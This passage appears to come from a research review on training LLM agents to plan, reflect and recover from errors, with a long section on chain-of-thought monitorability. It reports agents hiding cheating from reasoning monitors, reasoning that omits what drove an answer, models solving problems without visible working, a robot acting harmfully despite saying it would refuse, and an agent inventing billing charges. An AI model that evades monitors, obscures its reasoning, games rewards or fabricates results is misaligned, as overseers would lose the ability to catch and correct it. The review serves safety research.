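The way a harness labels text can also hide a model's ability to find mistakes. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in an agent's reasoning and asked it to check its work. They also presented the same claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In the settings with a clear effect, the best label raised the rate at which models identified and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected a mathematical error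 in its own reasoning, but rejected 87% of the same errors when they appeared as memories.

The new label mainly made the models say what was wrong. They had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so this result doesn't mean that relabeling makes agents more accurate. Repeating the claim also singles it out, which is part of finding an error. But the experiment suggests that studies relying on what an agent says, such as Kraishan's, may underestimate what it can detect.

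Agents sometimes have the evidence they need to find their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that most records already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure. The agents detected an error in about a third of the runs, but never removed its effects. These runs show that agents can overlook useful evidence or notice a problem without fixing it, and training could address both. Because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often agents repair errors overall.

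The reply is therefore strong against the earliest evidence. Huang and colleagues tested prompting, and a model that revises badly when prompted might revise well after training. Kraishan's failed prompt isn't evidence against training either. Agent-R performed much better after practice at repairing failures, and small models improved after being trained to check mathematical solutions. Both results suggest that training can at least partly correct the weakness.

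This argument is less convincing for errors that models make naturally. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case learning to say "wait" more often wouldn't help. Having an agent practice on its own failures, as ReflectPO does, also raised the agent's repair rate only slightly.

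General training in reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make agents recover from their mistakes. Kraishan's reasoning models recovered no more often than their ordinary counterparts. Training would probably have to target recovery itself, for instance by injecting faults while the agent practices. It would also have to teach agents to both detect and correct errors, because the agents in *SecondChance* often left an error in place after learning exactly where it was.

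An agent can't find some errors by reflecting on the existing record. If a tool returns a wrong price and nothing in the record contradicts it, the agent can discover the mistake only by looking elsewhere. Training could teach it when to check, but the new information would still come from outside the model. Other errors are impossible to undo. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 BFCL attempts to find out when repair stopped being possible. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so the agent would have had to catch the error before acting.

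## The worry that rewarded reasoning becomes less informative

Some mistakes can't be undone, so overseers (the people or programs that watch an agent) have to catch them beforehand. This is one reason they want the agent to state its plan. They can read "put the mug in the coffee machine" and object that the mug is dirty before the agent acts. They can also learn what went wrong from an honest reflection afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, overseers can catch far more misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions and outputs alone.

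These hopes depend on the agent's plans and reflections matching what it does and why. Training might weaken that match, because an agent rewarded for its plans and reflections learns to write whatever scores well.

### Training agents to check a plan for harm

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method developed at Microsoft. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can then write a safety check covering possible harm, whether the action is reversible, and any risks in recent tool results. The agent then acts, gives a final answer, or refuses with a reason, which ends the attempt.

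The agent makes four attempts at each training task. A language model acts as the judge, comparing every pair of attempts and choosing the safer and more appropriate one. A win is worth 1 point and a tie 0.5, so an attempt that beats two others and ties with the third scores 2.5. The full reward is

$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{fmt}} - p_{\text{len}}$$

where $r_{\text{align}}$ is the score from the comparisons, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is up to 2 points for correct formatting, and $p_{\text{len}}$ is a penalty for turns of more than 400 tokens. GRPO uses this reward to update the agent. Comparing pairs helps because a judge that simply labeled all four attempts acceptable would give each an advantage of zero.

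The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents refused on AgentHarm, a test that pairs harmful tasks with harmless versions of them.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 | 87 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86 | 89 | 13 | 23 |
| Phi-4 | 94 | 88 | 43 | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98 | 98 | 34 | 39 |

Qwen2.5 improved most, and its score for carrying out harm fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4 had refused too often, and training made it more useful but less safe. These figures come from one training run per model. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 run six times, the model's refusal rate on harmful tasks varied from 75% to 94%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

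The separate safety check seems mainly to have made the agent more likely to refuse harmful tasks. A version of Qwen2.5 trained without it refused only 59% of them, which is outside the range of the repeated runs. But that version did less harm on the harmful tasks it accepted, and its overall harm score of 0.12 was within the range of those runs.

After training, Qwen3 4B wrote a separate safety check on only 0.1% of its turns and kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking, so an overseer relying on the checks would have had almost nothing to read. The judge also read the agent's reasoning when it compared attempts, so reassuring text could have earned reward. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's action need not follow from its safety check.

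A model can also give the right answer about an action and then do something else. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a study of household robots, GPT-6 Astra was given harmful instructions in 15 trials. It never refused, and it completed the harmful action in four trials. In one, it dropped a vitamin tablet into a children's snack bowl. The paper's remedy needs no training. Before the robot starts moving, the program shows the same model the camera images and asks whether it would carry out the instruction.

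Reviewing a plan is also of limited use if the agent departs from it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of trouble with agents and found that in 763 of them, or 11.5%, the agent had strayed from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. This is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often agents stray overall.

### How reward can separate words from actions

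Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the reward whenever the mug agent writes "I checked that the mug is clean", but can't tell whether the agent looked. Looking takes an extra step, which lowers the reward by 0.05. If the mug is dirty, looking saves the task, which adds 1. Looking therefore raises the average reward only if more than 5% of mugs are dirty. The 0.2 doesn't change this, because the agent gets it whether or not it looks. If only 2% of mugs are dirty, the highest-scoring agent writes the sentence every time and never looks.

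Training makes a sentence more likely if it earned reward, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Penalties create a similar problem, since an agent can avoid a penalty for worrying text by changing either its behavior or just the text.

This argument shows that rewarded reasoning could become less informative, but not that it must. The text an agent writes becomes part of its context and can affect its later actions. A model may also need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem, which limits how much the text can differ from the way the model solves it. Experiments are needed to measure how much they differ in practice.

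### What reasoning leaves out

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced an answer or action. Researchers often test it with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favors option B. If the model chooses B only when it has the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning says so:

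$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}$$

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this test on two reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is a poor sign that the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

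Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying the same cases also gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Low faithfulness therefore isn't a fixed feature of reasoning models, and the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that models often leave out something important.

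The Anthropic study also found that training with outcome rewards improved faithfulness modestly before the improvement leveled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Because this training did not reward the content of the reasoning, the result shows that even unrewarded reasoning can omit what an overseer most needs to know.

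However, hint tests may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In one example, a model given a hint reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which led it to the hinted answer. The hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, so the text did reflect how the model reached its answer. But an overseer reading the text wouldn't learn what had prompted the strange argument.

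### Reflections that agree with the first answer

Reflections can also be less informative than they look. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and counted each stretch of text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

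More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Confirming a right answer is fine, but models also confirmed wrong ones, so "I checked this and it is correct" gives an overseer only weak evidence that the check was useful. The study doesn't cover agents, whose reflections might be better because they also get feedback from their environment.

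Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from examples of reflection. They fine-tuned copies of two models on solutions cut off at the first possible answer, and other copies on solutions that continued to the sixth. Each set contained the same amount of text. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by about 4 points, but 3.75 of those came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflections. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions show a model several ways to solve the same problem. So higher final accuracy after training on reflections doesn't show that a model has become better at reflecting.

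### Changing the text to see if the action changes

A more direct test is to alter an agent's plan or reasoning and watch what the agent does. Few researchers have done this with agents, and most of the tests use artificial settings or plans that the agent didn't write.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, provide the most detailed results. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a text grid where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent reasons before each move, and the researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the agent choose a move immediately.

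Early in its reasoning, the agent assigned an average probability of 35% to the move it eventually made. By the final quarter, this had risen to 92%. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, well before the agent stated a choice. In the 753 decisions with a clearly stated choice, the median gap between these two points was 523 tokens.

Okcu and colleagues then gave the agent the map from one decision with part of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. The agent mostly followed the borrowed reasoning. It gave the move that reasoning had led to a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made on that map 13% to 17%.

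A single added sentence could change the agent's choice of move. The researchers inserted a statement that the agent's second-favorite move was correct. When the agent gave the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, it switched every time. When that probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

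Changing the reasoning often changed the agent's move, which is evidence that the reasoning affected its decisions. But much of the reasoning came after the agent's preference had settled, so an overseer reading the second half may mostly see support for a decision already made. The agent also didn't always act on its accurate statements. In three failures that the researchers examined, it correctly answered that a wall blocked its way but still chose to walk into it.

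Coding agents can keep parts of their usual approach when their plan changes. *From Plan to Action* (2026) studied agents that fix software problems using a standard plan with four phases: finding the relevant code, reproducing the problem, writing a fix and checking it. When the researchers removed a phase, the agents still showed traces of the standard plan, and some kept checking their fixes without the checking phase. The extra checking is harmless and probably helpful, but it shows that an overseer can't learn everything an agent will do from its plan.

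Agents sometimes solved problems they had previously failed once the reproduction phase was removed from their plan. They had failed mainly because they couldn't write a good test to reproduce the problem. The plan therefore affected their work, though not always for the better. The researchers supplied these plans, and an agent might treat its own plan differently.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a robot's model wrote out its reasoning, and researchers swapped the object names in that text before the robot acted, leaving the instruction unchanged. The swap hurt the robot's performance more than six other ways of corrupting the reasoning, which suggests that the robot relied on the text to decide which object to handle.

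Such edits can be misleading if they don't resemble anything the model would write. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits and sentences from other models had relatively little effect on the model's behavior, while replacement sentences it generated itself had much larger effects. So if an edit doesn't change the behavior, that doesn't prove the reasoning has no effect. The paper also found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did, so the most alarming sentence in a record may not be the one that influences its behavior most.

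Other designs are useful but harder to interpret. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and rerunning everything that follows. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares a model's internal state with and without a plan in its context. Because the actions are the same in both cases, the comparison can show whether the internal state still reflects the plan, but not whether the plan changed the model's behavior. Some of the difference may also come from having extra text in the context rather than from what that text says.

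The most useful experiment would make the same edits to an agent's plans or reflections before and after training that rewards them. If the edits changed the agent's actions less after training, the reward would probably have weakened the link between its reasoning and its actions. Okcu and colleagues tested a model that had already finished training, so their results can't show whether this happens.

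### Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning

The evidence about penalties is better. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalizing a coding agent when a monitor flagged its reasoning. Under strong optimization pressure, the agent kept cheating at its tasks, but its reasoning showed fewer signs of it. They also argued that reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring without being perfectly faithful, which is a reason to avoid making it less informative.

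In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly call readable reasoning an imperfect but promising safeguard, and ask developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

More recently, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarizes experiments that began with models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The causes were training against a monitor, training to shorten the reasoning, and fine-tuning on artificial documents. So a developer who only wants shorter reasoning, and never penalizes bad thoughts, may still make the reasoning harder to monitor.

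Reasoning may become less informative even if nobody rewards or penalizes it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined two indirect signs of how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor: how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes to the model's architecture improved its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase its control over what it writes in its reasoning.

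Wang and colleagues describe both signs as imperfect, but conclude that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as the models become more capable. OpenAI was more optimistic in an earlier study, which found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning and that more training after pretraining was associated with less control. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how developers use it.

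The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

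According to the same account, recent models were better at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, but struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior would require long reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for long agent tasks, but less so for a single action that an agent can plan without writing anything.

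These trends complicate the case against rewarding plans and reflections, because the text may become less informative even if developers don't reward it. Rewarding it would still add another source of damage.

### Rewarding a separate report

One reply is to have the agent reason privately and then write a visible plan or report. Training would directly reward only the plan or report, and an overseer could use the private reasoning to check the report.

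The evidence supports keeping access to both the private reasoning and the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where open models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, someone reading only the visible answer would have missed the hint's influence. In 11.8%, neither text mentioned the hint. The two texts diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

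These models were not trained under the proposed division, so the results can't show whether it works. They do show that visible text may need much improvement before an overseer can rely on it. Rewarding a report for sounding complete would repeat the original problem, so some researchers instead train models to report honestly afterwards.

The division also can't be complete, because the same weights produce both kinds of text. Training the agent to write confident reports could make its private reasoning more confident too, even though that reasoning isn't rewarded. It's unclear whether this happens enough to matter. The proposal still seems better than penalizing private reasoning, given what happened when Baker and colleagues tried that.

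### Using rules instead of a reader's impression

Another reply is to base rewards for reasoning only on events in the environment. RLVMR's rules, for example, can reward a reflection when a valid new action follows a failed one. An agent can't earn this reward just by pleasing a judge. In the earlier example, a rule could reward the agent for inspecting the mug rather than for writing that it had.

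Such rules keep the reward closer to useful behavior, and RLVMR's results on wasted actions and recovery suggest they can work. But they can still reward a false explanation if the right action follows it. The Anthropic result suggests the same limit, since a reward that depends on outcomes gives a model no reason to either hide or mention a shortcut.

Bakker and Anwar propose a reward that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, and that needs no monitor or labels. *RAGEN-2* used the same measure to see how much an agent's reasoning revealed about its task, whereas here it shows how much the reasoning reveals about the output. Suppose an agent is equally likely to wash a mug or put it straight into the coffee machine. The mutual information is one bit if the agent's reasoning always reveals which it will do, and zero if the reasoning is the same in both cases.

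The reward made reasoning easier to monitor in all three kinds of model whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. In the other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This is encouraging evidence that rewarding reasoning need not make it less informative. However, reasoning that helps an overseer predict an action doesn't necessarily explain it. An overseer who reads "I will put the mug in the machine" knows what the agent is about to do and can stop it, but doesn't know why the agent thinks the mug is clean.

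## Whether this training makes agents more robust

Overseers who read an agent's plans will still miss some mistakes, so an agent also has to cope when something goes wrong. Supporters of training in planning and reflection say that it makes agents more robust, but they use the word for at least four different things. A robust mug agent might:

1. succeed at a kind of task it never trained on, such as cooling an apple
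2. succeed although a tool fails or returns bad data, for example if the game wrongly lists the mug as clean
3. recover from its own errors, such as putting a dirty mug in the coffee machine
4. get the same result every time it repeats a task.

An agent can have one of these without the others. RLVMR's success on unseen household tasks is evidence about the first, and ReflectPO's small gain in repairs is evidence about the third. Most of the studies below measure the second.

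Researchers measure the fourth less often than the others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ runs of the same task. Suppose one agent always solves 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving any task on each run. Both average 60%, but the first has a pass^4 of 60% and the second has a pass^4 of $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$.

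Agents can also vary in how they do a task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models. When a model repeated a task, it mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average agreement of 0.87 out of 1), but the inputs it gave those tools varied more (0.69). *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) trained agents with a reward for consistent behavior, and they became more consistent, though an agent can also be consistent by failing the same way every time.

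### A test with noise added

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the second kind of robustness by adding noise to existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, shops and travel. Tool noise includes failed calls, missing data and wrong facts. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions and changes of topic.

A language model writes the noise. The researchers tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to OpenAI's o3 while leaving the tasks solvable, then used the same instructions for every agent. An agent scores

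$$I_{\text{result}} \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} I_i$$

where $I_{\text{result}}$ is 1 if the final result is right, and $I_i$ is 1 if step $i$ stays on course. One bad step makes the whole score zero. This is a useful precaution, since a successful result can hide an unrepaired error, as *SecondChance* found.

On τ²-bench, every model's score dropped more with tool noise than with user noise. GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% with tool noise and to 72% with user noise.

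### Agent-Reflex: recovery rules from failed attempts

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, tried to teach an agent to handle such failures by reflecting. They trained Qwen3-8B in three stages.

#### Finding the rules

The researchers first ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families. Unavailable servers accounted for about a third, and permission problems and timeouts together accounted for another third.

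They then built 557 simulated environments modeled on popular online services, each with a database, tools and 60 tasks. During an attempt, the program replaced each tool result with an error 20% of the time, so an agent that made ten calls had an 89% chance of getting at least one error.

Nine models, with 4 to 284 billion parameters, attempted the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and turned the differences into 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for a hotel-booking service is that creating a payment link starts a booking but doesn't prove that anyone has paid.

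#### Practicing with the rules

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reflective example:

- The program takes a failed attempt, goes back to just before the first mistake, adds the relevant rule and lets Qwen3-8B continue.
- Qwen3-8B starts the task again from the beginning, with the rule in its context.
- A simulated user turns the rule into a correction, and Qwen3-8B continues the failed attempt. Some of the user's advice is deliberately wrong, so that the agent doesn't learn to obey every correction.

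The program keeps only attempts that complete the task, and deletes the rule before training. With ordinary successes added, this gave 54,000 examples.

The first kind of example teaches the agent to respond well when something goes wrong, but gives it little practice at undoing its own mistakes. Suppose the tap fails and an agent then puts the dirty mug in the coffee machine. Qwen3-8B restarts from the point where the tap has failed but the mug is still in its hand, so it only has to choose a better next action.

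#### A teacher with the rules

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, two of them in a noisy environment, and the program compares their rewards as in GRPO. A privileged teacher also scores every token the agent wrote. The teacher is the same model with the recovery rules in its context. If the agent gave a token probability $p$ and the teacher gives it $q$, the token gets the weight

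$$w = \frac{q^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + q^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weight responds to disagreement. Training raises the token's probability in proportion to $w$. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, a token that the teacher favors ($q = 0.9$) gets a weight of 0.64, and one that it disfavors ($q = 0.1$) gets 0.17. LoongReflect's teacher can push the agent away from a bad action, whereas this one only supports it less. Discouraging bad actions is mostly left to the outcome reward.

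#### How much more robust the agent became

The table gives average scores on five tool-use benchmarks, then on τ²-bench and VitaBench with and without noise. EnvScaler and Agent-World are earlier methods that train agents in large collections of simulated environments. The last three figures for NoisyAgent come from its own paper.

| Agent, 8B | Five benchmarks | Two benchmarks, no noise | Same two, with noise | Share kept |
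|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 40.2 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 65% |
| Agent-R | 40.1 | 19.0 | 11.2 | 59% |
| Reflexion | 44.7 | 20.7 | 13.7 | 66% |
| NoisyAgent | 43.4 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |
| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 26.9 | 18.2 | 68% |
| Agent-World | 53.6 | – | – | – |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 39.8 | 29.1 | 73% |

Agent-Reflex came first on the five benchmarks, slightly outperforming a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training, which scored 57.7. Agent-Reflex wasn't trained on these benchmarks, so the result is some evidence of the first kind of robustness, though all five involve tool calls similar to those in its training.

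Agent-Reflex also scored highest with noise, but mainly because it had become better at the tasks overall. If it had kept only 65% of its noise-free score, as the untrained model did, it would have scored about 26. So only about 3 points of its 16.8-point gain come from losing less to noise. This estimate is rough because the stricter scoring rule applies only to the noisy runs. NoisyAgent kept a larger share of its noise-free score and scored higher on the VitaBench half (14.2 versus 12.3).

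Agent-Reflex did better on a more direct measure of robustness, which is how often noise diverted the agent. This happened in 28.5% of its runs, compared with 44.8% for EnvScaler and 56.1% for the untrained model.

Dong and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. These are the scores with noise:

| Version | τ²-bench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without restarts just before the mistake | 41.3 | 8.9 |
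| Without restarts from the beginning | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without the teacher | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Without the teacher's weights | 44.5 | 10.4 |
| Untrained model | 20.2 | 4.4 |

Every part of the training helps, but on τ²-bench none accounts for more than 4.6 points of a 25.7-point gain. No test removes all three kinds of reflective example at once, which would show how much an agent gains from ordinary successes and reinforcement learning alone.

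In a separate comparison with equal training budgets, the third stage did better than both GRPO and noisy reinforcement learning without a teacher. The teacher therefore seems to help beyond the effect of exposure to noise. However, the teacher's rules drew on attempts by nine models, which the other two methods didn't have.

### Noise without lessons in reflection

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent needs those lessons. Its method, NoisyAgent, rewards the agent only for task success and gives it no examples of reflection. The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. NoisyAgent compares noisy attempts only with each other, so an attempt doesn't lose credit just because its tools failed. It adds more noise once the agent does nearly as well with noise as without it.

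The table averages success rates across the six areas of τ²-bench and VitaBench that the researchers tested.

| Training | 8B, noise | 8B, no noise | 32B, noise | 32B, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 22.1 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 | 32.1 | 37.7 |

Adding noise to training raised scores on the noisy tests by about 4 points for the smaller model and nearly 5 for the larger one, and on the ordinary tests by less than 2. This is clear evidence that an agent can become more robust to noise without any direct training in reflection. But the benefit depends on how much of the training is noisy. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the 8B agent scored 21.5 with the full method, 16.0 without noise in training, and 13.3 when every training attempt was noisy.

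Training with noise didn't make the agent noticeably more consistent. On noisy tasks that it solved at least once in four runs, it succeeded in about 62% of runs, compared with 61% for the agent trained without noise.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Bench2Robust* that help at run time can improve robustness more than training does. They gave agents customer-service tasks in which up to 40% of tool calls failed. Some failures disappeared on a retry, while others required a different tool. Qwen3-4B completed 64.3% of tasks without failures and 20.1% with them. Reinforcement learning raised its completion rate with failures to 26.4%. Giving the untrained model notes on how to recover from each kind of failure raised the rate to 36.9%, and combining the notes with training raised it to 40.8%.

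The trained behavior carried over only slightly to other work. Without notes, the agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on BFCL.

### PALADIN: errors that announce themselves

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), a study of explicit tool failures, reports much larger gains. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 50,000 examples, four in five of which contained a failure and a recovery. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, and training gave extra weight to the corrective steps. When a tool fails at run time, a program also finds the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and supplies the recovery action stored with it.

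Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.75% of failures before training, 61.4% after training but without the stored recoveries, and 89.86% with the full method (the main results table gives 89.68%). Training therefore accounts for roughly 38 points and the stored recoveries for another 28.

CRITIC, a rival method that detects errors and chooses from ready-made recovery actions, scored 76.3%. With all four models tested, it did better than a version of PALADIN that had no stored recoveries. As in *Bench2Robust*, a good list of recovery actions was at least as useful as training.

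GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the recoveries, using guidelines that listed the expected responses. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to give responses that GPT-5 grades highly. Vuddanti and colleagues report that recovery carries over to unseen errors, but the recovery rates for this test match their main results to the decimal, so the test adds little evidence.

#### Does this carry over to silent failures?

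PALADIN offers little reason to think this training helps agents with errors that show no visible sign. The failures it covers are mostly error codes, timeouts and malformed replies, and a program can't look up a remedy for an error that nobody has noticed. With training, Gemma falsely claimed success after 17% of failures, down from 71%, but these failures were visible too.

Agent-Reflex provides better evidence. The errors in its training were explicit, yet it also did well when tools returned plausible but misleading or incomplete data. Its score with misleading data was 39% above the average of the three agents compared, its largest lead for any type of tool noise. Its lead with incomplete data was 9%.

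The gain may have come from practice with visible errors, which could have made the agent more careful in general, or from the many recovery rules that also require it to check results against the user's request. In both studies the bad data came from the tools, so neither shows whether the agent would notice its own mistakes, such as the dirty mug.

### Recovering from the agent's own mistakes

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly, using 619 failed attempts by six models at long desktop tasks. In one attempt, an agent skipped seven real billing profiles at step 14 and made up the charges, which then ended up in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. In 60% of the failures, the problem became apparent only at the last step.

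The researchers restored the computer to its state just after a mistake, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task from 23.7% of these points, GPT-5.5 from 21.7% and Qwen3.5-35B from 0.35%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B on successful repairs that a model had made with the help of hints, which they removed before training. Recovery rose by about 10 points, and the share of runs in which the agent noticed errors rose by 12 percentage points.

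Further training the same model on successful attempts without repairs raised its ordinary success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. Training on repairs raised ordinary success to 24.5%. This is strong evidence that agents learn something from repairs that they don't learn from ordinary successes.

The agent could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, and repairing a mistake that no longer appeared in them remained an unsolved problem. To find such a mistake, the agent would have to return to the original application.

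*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own failed tool calls. A second model added a diagnosis to each failure, and the agent then practiced several recoveries. The agent's recovery rate on BFCL rose by 5.7 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. Unlike the billing mistake, these errors produced feedback from the tool.

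### AREX-2: from programming to web research

If reflection is a general skill, an agent should be able to learn it in one field and use it in another. *AREX-2* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 27-billion-parameter model. A teacher agent worked for hours on machine learning and programming tasks, repeatedly submitting a solution, receiving a score and revising. The researchers kept the attempts that ended well, including any failed rounds. They fine-tuned the model only on the steps that made progress, but left the failures in its context.

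On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, AREX-2 scored 84.0%. Two models from the team's earlier project, *AREX* (2026), scored 82.5% with 122 billion parameters and 70.7% with 4 billion. AREX-2's accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 turns to 84.0% with an average of 143, without feedback on whether its answers were right.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. AREX-2 also trained on the earlier project's web-research examples, so web research wasn't new to it. It also started from Qwen3.8, while the earlier models were built on Qwen3.5, according to *AREX Turbo*, a page describing them. The newer starting model could explain some or all of the lead. Training Qwen3.8 on only the old web-research examples would settle the question.

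Given the same written guidance and number of rounds, the starting model won a medal in 68.2% of machine learning competitions, and AREX-2, the model after training, won one in 81.8%. The training clearly helped, but it had covered this kind of task.

### The studies side by side

Gains are in percentage points or points out of 100.

| Study | Model size | Training | Kind of robustness | Baseline | Gain |
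|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 8B | Corrected attempts, then noise and a teacher | Faulty tools and unclear users | EnvScaler, 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | 8B | As above | Unfamiliar benchmarks | Agent-World, 53.6 | 5.0 |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues | 8B | Outcome reward with noise | Faulty tools and unclear users | Same method without noise, 22.1 | 3.8 |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues | 4B | Task reward with tool failures | Faulty tools | Untrained model, 20.1 | 6.3 |
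| Vuddanti and colleagues | 12B | Recoveries written by GPT-5 | Faulty tools | Untrained model, 23.75 | 66 with stored recoveries, 38 without |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | 8B | Practice after failed tool calls | Own errors, with feedback | Accuracy without the method, 42.75 | 4.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 35B | Successful repairs | Own errors, mostly silent | Same model trained on clean successes, 0.35 | 10.0 |
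| Qian and colleagues | 27B | Long attempts at improvement | A different kind of task | Earlier 122B model, 82.5 | 1.5 |

The baselines differ too much for us to rank the methods by their gains. The comparisons by Chen, Cai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues are the most informative, because each changes the kind of practice but keeps the starting model the same. None of the eight comparisons measures whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs.

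Stronger models also contributed to several of the gains. GPT-5 wrote PALADIN's recoveries, so Gemma may have learned facts about tools as well as how to recover. Agent-Reflex reduces this problem by training Qwen3-8B on its own actions, but a much larger model wrote the rules behind those actions.

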